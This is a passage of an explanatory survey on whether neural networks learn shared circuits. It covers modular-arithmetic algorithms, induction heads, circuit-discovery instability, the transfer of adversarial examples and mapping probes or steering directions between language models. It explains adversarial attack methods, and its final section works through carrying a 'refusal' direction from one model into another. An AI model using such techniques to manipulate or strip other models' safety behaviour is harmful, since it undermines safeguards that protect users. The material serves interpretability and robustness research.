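Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered the first circuit of this kind in 2023, in a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113. The transformer placed the numbers on circles at a few frequencies and appeared to add their angles. Adding angles requires multiplying their sines and cosines, because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and attention can do this multiplication.

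In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether other networks learn the same algorithm. They trained transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with attention fixed at a constant. The networks with ordinary attention seemed to use Nanda's algorithm, which they called the Clock, while the others seemed to use a different one, which they called the Pizza.

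The Pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. On the 12-hour clock, 9 and 5 sum to 2, and their midpoint lies at 210 degrees, halfway out from the centre. The pair 1 and 1 also sums to 2, and its midpoint lies at 30 degrees, on the rim. Both midpoints are on the same line through the centre, as is the midpoint of every other pair that sums to 2. The network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it falls in. This requires absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily, but no multiplication.

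Opposite numbers cause trouble. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The Pizza's score for a candidate answer is therefore weaker when the inputs are far apart:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Zhong and colleagues isolated each of three circles in a network with constant attention (the Pizza network). The Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in the output scores for each circle, compared with 75 percent for the Clock formula. Accuracy was 33 percent with one circle and 91 percent with all three, because inputs that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. A network with ordinary attention (the Clock network) kept 100 percent accuracy with three circles, and its scores depended much less on the distance between the inputs. Gradient symmetry, which measures whether the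 output responds in the same way to small changes in either input, was 99 percent for the Pizza network and 33 percent for the Clock network.

Zhong and colleagues then blended constant and ordinary attention in different proportions. Networks switched from Pizza to Clock quite sharply as the share of ordinary attention rose, and wider networks needed a larger share to switch. All the networks learned to solve the same problem perfectly, but they used different algorithms, which looked like a clear counterexample to the universality hypothesis.

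But both algorithms described a minority of the networks. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers, and between 6 and 12 percent of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in circles. Others arranged them along lines or in three-dimensional curves, and the researchers left these other arrangements for later work. Their test for circles was strict, so some of the networks that failed it may use the same waves in a less tidy form.

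### Matrices or cosets

Addition on a clock is a simple example of a group, a set of operations that one can combine and undo. The matrix algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues reported applies to any finite group. After multiplying the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) for inputs a and b, the network scores each candidate c by

trace(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹))

The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. It is largest for the identity matrix, and the product equals the identity when c is the right answer. If the matrices are rotations in a plane, the score is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the Clock is a special case.

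Chughtai and colleagues' main example was a network that combines rearrangements of five objects, of which there are 120. Two families of matrices explained 85 percent of the variance in its output scores. When they removed the part of the hidden activations that encoded the larger family's product, the loss rose from almost zero to 7.55, compared with about 4.8 for random guessing. They found the same signs of matrix multiplication in networks trained on seven groups, with two architectures and four seeds for each. Across 50 seeds of the five-object task, most networks learned two families of matrices and some learned more. One six-dimensional family never appeared.

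In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up with 128 networks trained on rearrangements of five objects and 100 trained on rearrangements of six, but reached a different conclusion. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except for a one-dimensional family that only records whether a rearrangement is odd or even. In their account, neurons detect, for example, whether object 1 ends up in position 5. The rearrangements that put it there form a coset, a subset of the group whose members share a property of this kind.

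A neuron can use addition to check whether two successive rearrangements of five objects move object 1 to position 5. The first rearrangement moves object 1 to an intermediate position, and the second moves the object in some intermediate position to position 5. Object 1 reaches position 5 only if these two intermediate positions are the same. Suppose the neuron assigns the five positions the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for the first rearrangement, and the same values with opposite signs for the second. The two values then sum to zero exactly when the positions match. With 25 such checks, one for each pairing of object and position, a network can identify any of the 120 rearrangements.

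More than 99 percent of the neurons showed some concentration on cosets, and in most of these the inputs were almost constant within each coset. Removing the neurons that showed no concentration left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-object networks. Stander and colleagues also replaced the ReLU, which discards negative sums, with an absolute value. In the coset account, negative sums are as informative as positive ones, so this change should help. It reduced the loss, which the matrix account doesn't predict. They also proved that counting shared cosets would make the output scores correlate with the traces, so Chughtai's evidence from the outputs fitted both accounts.

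Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) partly reconciled the matrix and coset accounts in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They trained 100 networks on the five-object task and found both patterns in every network. They prove that if one neuron's weights for one input have both patterns, those weights must also have a more specific structure. The matrices shuffle a small set of vectors among themselves, such as five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and the neuron measures where one of these vectors lands along a fixed direction.

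This explained why networks learn one four-dimensional family of matrices much more often than another, which Chughtai and colleagues had observed and found puzzling. A full circuit uses a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors. The common family can work with 5 vectors, so its circuit takes at least 25 neurons, while the rare one needs 10 vectors and therefore at least 100 neurons. This difference in size accounts for some of the apparently arbitrary variation between seeds.

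Wu and colleagues also used each explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for the real network, which is a harder test than finding a pattern. They built an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, then calculated how far the real network's outputs could be from the idealised ones. If the idealised network scores the right answer above the others by more than this margin, the real network must get it right too. A good explanation should give a high guaranteed accuracy with less computation than trying every input.

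The coset explanation gave no accuracy guarantee for any of the 100 networks. Wu's explanation gave a guarantee of at least 95 percent for 45 of them, in about a third of the time exhaustive testing took. It gave no guarantee for roughly half, and many of these networks didn't match the explanation. In some, the fixed direction varied from neuron to neuron, and in others some pairs of vectors were missing. The lack of a guarantee doesn't refute an explanation, because the calculation may be too pessimistic. But both patterns had recurred in all 100 networks, while the fullest account of the mechanism held for only about half.

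The interventions were also less conclusive than they had seemed. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander's interventions on a network to which the coset explanation could not apply, and the results went in the same direction.

### A common algorithm beneath the differences

Two papers from 2025 argue that the disputes over modular addition were about details. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares the networks' solution to the Chinese remainder theorem, which breaks a problem with a large modulus into problems with smaller ones. On a 12-hour clock, for example, one can add 9 and 5 by tracking only the remainders after division by 3 and by 4. The sum leaves a remainder of 2 in both cases, and 2 o'clock is the only hour that does.

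A prime modulus such as 59 can't be broken up in this way. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks do something similar with approximate cosets, which are runs of numbers that lie close together on the circle for a given frequency. Each frequency narrows the answer down to one run, and several frequencies together pick out a single number. Neurons from Clock networks, Pizza networks and plain feed-forward networks looked alike after the kind of relabelling that turned frequency 5 into frequency 1 on the clock.

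The researchers trained feed-forward networks and transformers with one to four layers on a range of moduli. First-layer neurons nearly always followed the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b of the same frequency. Replacing the neurons with fitted waves usually preserved accuracy, although the later layers of transformers also needed a wave in a + b. The researchers proved that random frequencies are enough to separate right answers from wrong ones if their number is proportional to the logarithm of the modulus. The number of frequencies that networks learned also grew roughly logarithmically, except in feed-forward networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which learned nearly every possible frequency.

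Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, studied the shape formed by the activations of all the neurons that share a frequency. If the waves in a and b always have the same phase, so that they peak at the same number, the activations for all pairs of inputs fill a disc. Adding two points on a circle, as the Pizza does, produces the same shape. If the phases are independent, the activations form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which keeps the two inputs separate.

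Across hundreds of networks, both those with constant attention and those with ordinary attention mostly formed discs. The trained Clock network that Zhong and colleagues released also formed a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the Clock, as Zhong described it, is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. Feed-forward networks that received the two inputs side by side formed a torus rather than a disc.

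The two kinds of transformer were still not identical. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared where their neurons respond most strongly, using a distance that is 0 for identical distributions. The distance was 0.03 between the two transformers and 0.29 between feed-forward networks that add their inputs and those that keep them side by side. On Zhong's measure of gradient symmetry, however, the two transformers were 0.78 apart, not far below the 0.97 to 1.35 between other pairs of designs. With ordinary attention, the responses of a few first-layer neurons also included a wave that depends on a + b, as the Clock would require. Whether the two transformers share one circuit depends partly on whether these differences count.

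### Whether abstraction makes universality too easy

The answer to whether these networks share a circuit changes with the level of description:

| What is compared | Do the networks agree? |
|---|---|
| Responses of individual neurons | Not if the frequencies differ |
| Frequencies or families of matrices | They vary with the random seed |
| First-layer shape for one frequency | Disc or torus, depending on the design |
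| Use of waves around a circle | Yes, in most of the addition networks McCracken tested |
| The function computed | Yes, in every network that solves the task |

The last row is true by definition and gives no information about mechanism. Whenever two networks solve the same task, some description is general enough to fit both, so a shared description is evidence for universality only if it rules out some other ways a network could have solved the task.

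By this standard, parts of the 2025 accounts are weaker than they appear. McCracken and colleagues first expected networks to follow the exact Chinese remainder theorem when the modulus could be factored. They found that networks often learned only one frequency that divided the modulus, along with others that didn't, and they loosened the hypothesis to approximate cosets. Their definition allows a run of any length, even the whole circle. They acknowledge that any neuron that follows a wave satisfies their main theorem about approximate cosets.

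The shared geometry has a similar problem. A wave in a plus a wave in b is always a weighted sum of the cosine and sine for a and the cosine and sine for b. These four quantities are the coordinates of a torus, so any group of such neurons with the same frequency must form a torus or a flattened version of one. Once we know the neurons follow waves, finding one of these shapes in every network adds no evidence.

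Networks of several designs could have memorised a table instead of using waves, and the number of frequencies could have grown faster than it does. Both kinds of transformer could also have failed to form discs, as feed-forward networks with side-by-side inputs did. Wu's guarantees offer a more general safeguard, because a description too vague to constrain the outputs guarantees nothing. A researcher can also fix the level of description before looking at the second network and say what result would count against a match.

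### Induction heads

In language models, the strongest evidence for a recurring circuit concerns the one that contains induction heads. Suppose a text mentions "Zorvane Pell" and later repeats "Zorvane", and each word is one token. An attention head in an earlier layer marks "Pell" as the word that follows "Zorvane". At the second "Zorvane", the induction head attends to the position with that mark and raises the probability of "Pell" as the next word. This can work even if the names did not appear in the training data, because the circuit depends on the repetition rather than the words' meaning.

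*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) reviews the evidence that induction heads recur across models. Researchers have found them in models of various sizes, usually at similar relative depths. The heads develop along similar paths during training, and they depend on heads that attend to the previous token. Trott suggests two reasons why the finding generalizes. Researchers defined induction heads by operations on tokens rather than by a human concept such as sentiment, and copying from earlier text directly helps a model predict what comes next. Many models should therefore learn this simple, useful circuit.

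Researchers disagree about how much induction heads contribute to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Finding these heads in many models doesn't resolve the disagreement.

### Five ways in which circuits can correspond

The numbering of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary, so nobody should expect head 3 of layer 5 to do the same job in two models. Trott proposes five axes along which circuits might correspond instead:

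- **Functional:** the components meet the same definition of what they do.
- **Positional:** they are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
- **Developmental:** they appear at a similar point in training.
- **Relational:** they interact with other components in similar ways.
- **Configurational:** they occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activations.

A finding may generalise along one axis but not another. For example, the two toy networks with frequencies 1 and 5 correspond functionally but not configurationally.

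Trott tested the developmental and positional axes on heads that attend to the previous token, which induction circuits need. The models were nine seeds each of Pythia at 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, examined at 16 points in training on text from ten English stories. For each head h, Trott measured

R_h = (1/(n − 1)) Σᵢ A_h(i, i − 1)

where n is the number of tokens in a sentence, A_h(i, i − 1) is the share of attention that token i gives to the token before it, and the sum runs from the second token to the last. Trott then followed the highest-scoring head in each model.

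Strong attention to the previous token emerged consistently after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens, in all four model sizes. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95 percent of the variance in the highest scores across all models. Position varied considerably more than timing between seeds, and especially between sizes. Larger models developed the behaviour earlier and more steeply, and reached higher peaks.

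The 95 percent figure partly reflects the shape of the data. Scores stay low early in training and high later, so any curve that rises at about the right time will explain most of the variance. The higher peaks in larger models may also partly reflect selection, since the maximum is taken over more heads. All the models learned from the same data, and Tang and colleagues found that some supposedly different seeds in this suite had the same initial weights. Trott also notes that a head's attention pattern doesn't establish its function. The study is therefore good evidence that a simple behaviour appears on a similar schedule in closely related models, but it provides little evidence about models trained on other data.

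### Variation within a single model

Researchers can test a small network that does arithmetic modulo 59 on all 3,481 pairs of inputs. With a language model, they have to choose a sample of prompts, and that choice can change the circuit they find even when the model stays the same. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured the size of this effect in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*.

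Most methods for finding circuits begin with pairs of prompts. For a model that has to predict a year later than the one in the prompt, a researcher might run a clean prompt x and a corrupted prompt x′ with a different year. The importance of a connection e between two components is the change in output when e takes the value it had on the corrupted prompt while everything else starts from the clean one:

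S(e) = Y(x, e from x′) − Y(x, e from x)

Here Y measures how strongly the model favours the right answer. Researchers average each connection's S over many prompts and keep the most important connections as the circuit. Calculating S for every connection is slow, so they usually estimate it from gradients.

Méloux and colleagues tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three standard tasks: predicting a later year, making a verb agree with its subject, and identifying who receives something in a sentence. They resampled the prompts in each original dataset to make 100 new datasets, and ran the whole procedure on each. They also reworded prompts, changed how they corrupted them, and varied analytic choices such as whether to use the mean or median score.

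The circuits were highly unstable under nearly all of these changes. Even when the researchers calculated S exactly for every connection in GPT-2 small, on the task of identifying the recipient, a connection's importance varied widely between prompts of the same kind. The gradient estimates added more noise. On the task of predicting a later year, varying several analytic choices at once produced many different circuits in GPT-2 small, and no method gave consistently similar ones.

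Selecting only the top connections can magnify small errors. Suppose connection A has a true average importance of 0.10 and connection B has 0.08, and both vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 100 prompts, each average has a standard error of 0.05. If the errors are independent, B will rank above A about 39 percent of the time, and a published circuit with room for only one of them will then include the wrong one.

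Méloux and colleagues compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose two models have exactly the same circuit of 100 connections. Each analysis independently finds 70 of them and adds 30 wrong ones, few of which appear in both results. The results will share about 49 connections out of 151, for an index of 0.32. A researcher could easily report that the models solve the task differently, although two analyses of the same model would agree no better.

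Comparing circuits between models therefore also requires comparing them within each model, as with SAEs retrained on the same activations. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely resample their prompts and report how stable their circuits are. In the invented example, an index of 0.30 between two models would not indicate a difference, but 0.10 would.

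## Adversarial inputs that fool several models

Comparing circuits requires analysing both models, and each analysis adds its own errors. Reusing one model's input on the other is much simpler. Image classifiers for the same task accept the same pixels, so this kind of transfer needs no map between their activations.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. Given an image x, an attacker looks for a change δ, no larger than a limit ε, that makes the classifier mislabel x + δ while a person still sees the same picture. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly changes the pixels by a small amount in the direction that most favours the wrong answer, trimming the total change whenever it exceeds ε.

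Early researchers were surprised that an adversarial example made for one network often fooled others, including networks with a different architecture or trained on a separate sample of data. If the mistakes were accidents of one training run, other networks should not have shared them. In 2015, Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that adversarial changes to an input transfer because they line up with a model's weights. Liu and colleagues found in 2017 that this explanation did not hold for models trained on ImageNet, according to the history in Klause and Bunzel (2025), *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*.

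### Predictive but fragile patterns

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that adversarial examples transfer between models because of patterns in the training data. Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so it will use any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see that pattern. Some of these patterns are so faint that a tiny change to the input reverses them. Networks trained on similar data learn many of the same faint patterns, so a change that reverses one can mislead several of them.

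In their framework, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It therefore exists whether or not a network computes it, unlike the features that interpretability researchers look for. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it remains correlated after the worst change the limit allows:

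E[min over δ of y f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust.

An invented example shows how a feature can be both highly predictive and fragile. Suppose an image consists of 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1. In pictures of cats, each value is 0.01 higher or lower than average, following a fixed pattern, and in pictures of dogs the pattern is reversed. Each value also varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, so nobody could see the pattern. But a classifier that measures how far each value is shifted in the direction of the cat pattern, and averages over all 3,072 values, reduces the noise to 0.2/√3,072, or 0.0036. The signal is almost three times the noise, and the classifier is right 99.7 percent of the time. An attacker who shifts every value in a cat picture by 0.02 against the pattern replaces the cat signal with an equally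 strong dog signal.

### Learning from mislabelled images

To show that real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost every label looks wrong:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.
2. They assigned each training image a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that sends every class to another one.
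3. They altered the image slightly until the classifier put it in the target class.
4. They labelled the altered image with the target class, so that a picture of a dog might now carry the label "cat".
5. They trained a new classifier from scratch on these images alone.
6. They tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

They did the same with a version of ImageNet reduced to nine broad classes. The new classifiers did far better than chance, which is 10 percent for CIFAR-10 and 11 percent for the reduced ImageNet:

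| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, target class set by a rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new classifier's training data contained no normally labelled cats, yet the classifier learned to recognise cats. The alterations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats.

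Gabriel Goh showed that an alteration can also add a trace of a robust feature, such as a slightly more cat-like outline. The version with a fixed rule addresses this objection, as Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explain in *Discussion and Author Responses*. If the rule labels every dog "cat", the visible signs of a dog predict "cat" throughout training. A network that relied on them would call ordinary dogs cats and fail the test, so fragile patterns must have produced the 43.7 percent.

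To connect these patterns with transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on images altered to fool a ResNet-50, using the fixed rule. The better an architecture learned from these images, the more often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled a normally trained network of that architecture. This fits their explanation, although five architectures are few and might differ in other ways that affect both results. Training on images shaped by the ResNet-50 is also a form of distillation. The new networks' accuracy shows that other networks can learn the fragile patterns, but only the link with transfer suggests that they do so in normal training.

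### Adversarial examples that fool only one network

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that other adversarial examples have no such pattern behind them. PGD moves an image towards the target class, so it may pick up real signs of that class, such as the blue background common in photographs of planes. To avoid this, Nakkiran looked for an altered image x′ that minimises

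L(f, x′, target class) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, true class)

where L is the classification loss, f is the network under attack, and the fᵢ are ten siblings of f. The altered image has to fool f while the siblings continue to classify it correctly.

When each pixel could change by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, standard PGD fooled f 99.6 percent of the time, and the same images fooled a newly trained sibling 52.1 percent of the time. Nakkiran's method fooled f 98.6 percent of the time but the new sibling only 0.8 percent. The new sibling was not one of the original ten, so avoiding the patterns those ten share was enough to avoid the new sibling's patterns too.

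Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment. A network trained on the standard PGD images classified 23.7 percent of ordinary photographs correctly, but one trained on the non-transferable images classified only 2.5 percent correctly. The second network had instead learned to associate the visible content with the wrong labels, and it gave 76 percent of the photographs the class that the relabelling rule would have assigned.

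Adversarial examples can arise from overfitting, even when the data contain no fragile pattern. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 images that were almost entirely black or entirely white, with 10 percent of the labels wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But after the network fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 fooled it on almost every test image.

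Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results and said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They added that Nakkiran's images fit the trend they had reported, since networks learned nothing useful from the images and the images didn't transfer. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction and calls examples that don't come from useful features "adversarial bugs".

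Both sides therefore agree that transfer is evidence of a pattern in the data that several networks have learned. A failure to transfer shows only that the weakness is specific to one network. Nakkiran's examples still exploited a real property of the network f, since they fooled it 98.6 percent of the time.

### Transfer between training methods

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that a pattern can be useful for classification without being "truly useful". For example, if someone stamps a meaningless mark on every training image of a cat, a classifier will learn the mark. They set a stricter test, in which a truly useful feature, such as one people rely on, should also help networks that learn in other ways.

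They built one dataset that retained only the non-robust features of a supervised classifier, meaning one trained on labelled images, and another that retained only robust features. On each, they trained networks by four methods. One was ordinary supervised learning. The other three use no labels: contrastive learning gives altered copies of an image similar representations, masked image modelling fills in missing patches, and diffusion removes added noise. They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's representation and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with ordinary images. A feature's final score was its lowest ratio across the four methods:

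score = min over methods T of (accuracy from the feature alone / accuracy from ordinary images)

On CIFAR-10, the robust features scored 0.791 and the non-robust ones 0.307. With supervised learning alone, they scored almost the same, 0.854 and 0.823. Adversarial examples transferred well between three supervised architectures, but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method.

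The measurements are informative, but the conclusion depends on defining a real feature as one that transfers across all four methods. Because the score is a minimum, a feature that three methods can use still fails if the fourth is unsuitable. The patterns also came from a supervised classifier, which gives supervised learning an advantage.

The design of the images may matter more. In the non-robust dataset, the visible content of each image is unrelated to its label. Supervised training pushes a network to pick up the faint pattern, because nothing else predicts the label. Training without labels gives little pressure to keep that pattern, so the network will probably represent the visible objects instead. Its failure shows that the pattern isn't prominent without labels. The pattern is still in the data, and a supervised classifier still uses it, so it is real in the sense that matters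 for explaining that classifier.

"Noise" may be the wrong description of these patterns. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) suggest that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. They trained networks on images relabelled by a fixed rule, to control for leakage, and tested them on images rebuilt to keep only the features of a robust classifier. If the fragile patterns were unrelated to the visible ones, accuracy should have been no better than chance. It was 22 to 24 percent on nine ImageNet classes, about twice chance, but only 11 to 14 percent on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10 percent, so the overlap seems real but modest.

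*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the idea of non-robust features to medical imaging. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that these features can also mislead a classifier on unaltered images, and identifies a set of ordinary test images on which robust models do better than standard ones. A pattern can therefore be predictive on average and shared by many networks, but still cause errors on particular natural images.

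### Why inputs transfer and internal changes do not

An attacker with access to a network's internals can alter its activations instead of its input. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proves that these two kinds of attack transfer very differently, even between networks with identical behaviour.

Suppose a network turns an image x into H activations, φ(x), and outputs f(x) = w · φ(x), where w is a fixed vector of weights. A second network has activations Q⁻¹φ(x) and weights Qᵀw, for some invertible matrix Q. As with the rotated toy models, Q and Q⁻¹ cancel, so the two networks give the same output for every image. Any change to an image that fools the first network therefore causes the same error in the second, however different their activations are.

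Now suppose the attacker adds a vector δ to the activations. The first network's output changes by w · δ, and the second's by

(Qᵀw) · δ = w · (Qδ)

These are equal only if w · (Qδ) = w · δ, and for most choices of Q they are not.

To see how unlikely a match is, suppose Q is a random rotation (or reflection). The most damaging δ of a given length points along w, so the fraction of the damage that carries over is

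R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and Qw. A random rotation sends w in a random direction, and in a space with many dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one. The mean of R is therefore 0, its variance is 1/H, and its typical size is

E|R| ≈ √(2 / (πH))

With H = 4,096, a common width for language models, this is about 0.012. On average, the change affects the second network about 1 percent as much as the first, and half the time it pushes the second network's output the opposite way. A bound from the same proof shows that the chance of even a tenth of the effect carrying over, in either direction, is below three in a billion.

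The same result applies to a steering direction copied into another model without a map between the two models' activation spaces, so its failure there is not evidence against the original finding.

Real networks never behave identically, and they differ by more than a rotation, so Gupta and colleagues tested the prediction on ten ResNet18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The classifiers differed only in random seed, and each was about 95 percent accurate. The researchers took 20 images from one class and searched for a single change that would make a network assign all of them to another class. In some trials they changed the pixels, and in others the activations at one of four layers. They also varied the size of the change and the number of networks they optimised it against at once (one, three, five or seven).

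The pixel changes worked about as well on the other networks as on those used to find them, or slightly worse. Changes to the activations fooled the original networks but had little or no effect on the others. Larger changes did more damage to the original networks without transferring better, and optimising against more networks didn't help either. Only in the first layer did some activation changes partly transfer. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the networks' representations have not yet diverged much at that depth.

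The contrast between pixels and activations is clear, but the pixel result is less informative about fragile patterns than Nakkiran's result. The smallest limit on the change was 0.25. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, this limit is about eight times Nakkiran's and allows visible changes. Changes of that size could contain recognisable parts of the target class, which any good classifier should respond to.

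Gupta and colleagues found the same contrast in language models, with one exception. Internal changes did transfer between models fine-tuned from the same original, and those models' activations were still closely aligned.

### What a transferred input reveals about internals

The proof limits what an interpretability researcher can learn from adversarial transfer. If an altered image fools two networks, they respond alike to that alteration. This is more than agreement on ordinary photographs, because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. But infinitely many internal arrangements could produce this shared response.

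Work on superposition suggests that how a network arranges its features internally still matters. Because features in superposition have overlapping directions, an attacker can activate one by slightly activating many others. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained toy networks to store 100 features in 20 dimensions. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and training on adversarial examples reduced the superposition. They suggest that superposition could also explain the relabelling result, because the alterations would contain overlapping traces of features useful in ordinary photographs.

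Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, measured how often attacks transfer between toy networks trained from different seeds. The networks compress the evidence for several classes into fewer dimensions, then pick the strongest class. When certain classes tended to occur together in the training data, networks with different seeds arranged the classes at similar angles. Without such structure, the angles varied between seeds and only 5 percent of attacks transferred. Training data that paired the classes raised this to 33 percent, and a stronger pattern that fixed the whole arrangement raised it to 98 percent. All the networks were more than 95 percent accurate, so accuracy on ordinary inputs was not enough to make attacks transfer.

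In these networks, the best change for turning class j into class k is proportional to

Wᵀ(w_k − w_j)

where W is the matrix that turns the input into activations, and w_j and w_k are the vectors that read off the two classes. Rotating the activations rotates both parts, and the rotations cancel. Stevinson and colleagues therefore conclude that networks with the same angles between features are open to the same attacks.

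Two networks can have the same weaknesses but different angles, because stretching the activations and correcting the read-off vectors to match changes the angles but not the expression. In the toy networks, training had made the vectors that write each class into the activations almost the same as those that read it off, which rules out most such stretching, but it remains possible in networks where nothing enforces that link.

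Stevinson and colleagues also found that image classifiers trained from different seeds arrange their classes similarly. Tables of the similarities between class vectors correlated at 0.80 to 0.99 across seeds. This shared geometry may help explain why attacks transfer between such classifiers, but the experiment that links geometry to transfer used only toy networks.

Klause and Bunzel looked for a relation between internal similarity and attack transfer in 20 standard image classifiers. They scored the similarity of each pair of networks by averaging CKA over every pair of layers, then compared these scores with the success rates of 14 kinds of transferred attack. No attack showed a consistent correlation across networks. Size seemed to matter more, since attacks made on small, simple networks transferred more often and large networks were easier to fool.

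They did train a decision tree that predicted some success rates well. When the attacker aimed for a specific wrong class, the tree's predictions were within one percentage point of the actual rate 96 percent of the time for attacks that use only a network's outputs, and 91 percent of the time for Carlini–Wagner attacks. But these success rates varied little. The tree did worse than guessing the average for PGD and a related one-step attack, whose rates varied most. Its inputs also included the number of layers in each network, so it may have learned which networks are easy to fool without using their similarity.

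The study is weak evidence either way. Its similarity scores ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57, which makes a correlation hard to detect. Most of the attacks also succeeded 89 to 94 percent of the time on other networks, above the 87 percent average on the networks they were made for, which is hard to explain. Even with better measurements, similarity and transfer might be only loosely related, because two networks with identical outputs, and so identical weaknesses, can still have a low CKA.

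## Carrying probes and steering directions into another model

A direction from inside one model has to pass through a fitted map before anyone can test it in another, whereas an altered image can be tested directly. Since 2025, several groups have fitted such maps between language models and tested whether a probe or steering direction still works in the second model. Because they fit the map to the second model's own activations, some of the success may come from the map rather than from anything the two models share.

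### Fitting a map and measuring recovery

Suppose a researcher has found a direction that makes model A refuse requests and wants to know whether it works in model B. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Run both models on the same prompts and record the residual stream at each prompt's last token, at layers of similar relative depth. Both models have a last token even if they split the text differently.
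2. Fit a map that predicts B's activations from A's.
3. Find the direction in A, for example by subtracting its average activations on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones.
4. Send the direction through the map and rescale it to a suitable length for B.
5. Add it to B's activations while B writes its answers, and compare the effect with that of B's native direction and of random directions of the same length.

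Most studies fit the map by ridge regression. Let X hold A's activations and Y hold B's, with one row per prompt and the average subtracted from each column. Ridge regression finds the matrix W that minimises

‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The solution is W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY. A map between two models of width 4,096 has almost 17 million entries, and a few thousand prompts cannot determine them all. The penalty λ deals with this by shrinking the map towards zero wherever the data barely constrain it.

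The stricter alternative is a rotation. The standard method for finding one, orthogonal Procrustes, factors YᵀX into UΣVᵀ and discards Σ, which contains all the stretching, to leave UVᵀ.

To score a carried direction, researchers can compute its recovery, the share of the native direction's effect that it reproduces:

recovery = (E_carried − E₀) / (E_native − E₀)

Here E is the measured behaviour and E₀ is its value with no intervention. Suppose model B refuses 2 percent of harmless requests with no intervention, 80 percent with its native direction and 44 percent with the carried one. Recovery is (44 − 2)/(80 − 2), or 54 percent. It exceeds 100 percent if the carried direction has a larger effect than the native one, and it becomes unreliable when the native direction has little effect.

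### Steering directions go forward and probes go back

For a single activation vector, the map is h_B ≈ M h_A + b, where M is W transposed and b is an offset. If we push A's activations by δ, the mapped activations move by

M(h_A + δ) + b − (M h_A + b) = Mδ

The offset cancels, so a steering direction goes forward through M.

A probe needs different treatment because it computes a score, w · h_A. In model B we have only h_B, so we need a second map, fitted in the opposite direction, to estimate h_A from it. If that map is h_A ≈ N h_B + b′, the score becomes

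w · (N h_B + b′) = (Nᵀw) · h_B + w · b′

The last term is the same for every input, so the carried probe is Nᵀw, w multiplied by the transpose of the reverse map N.

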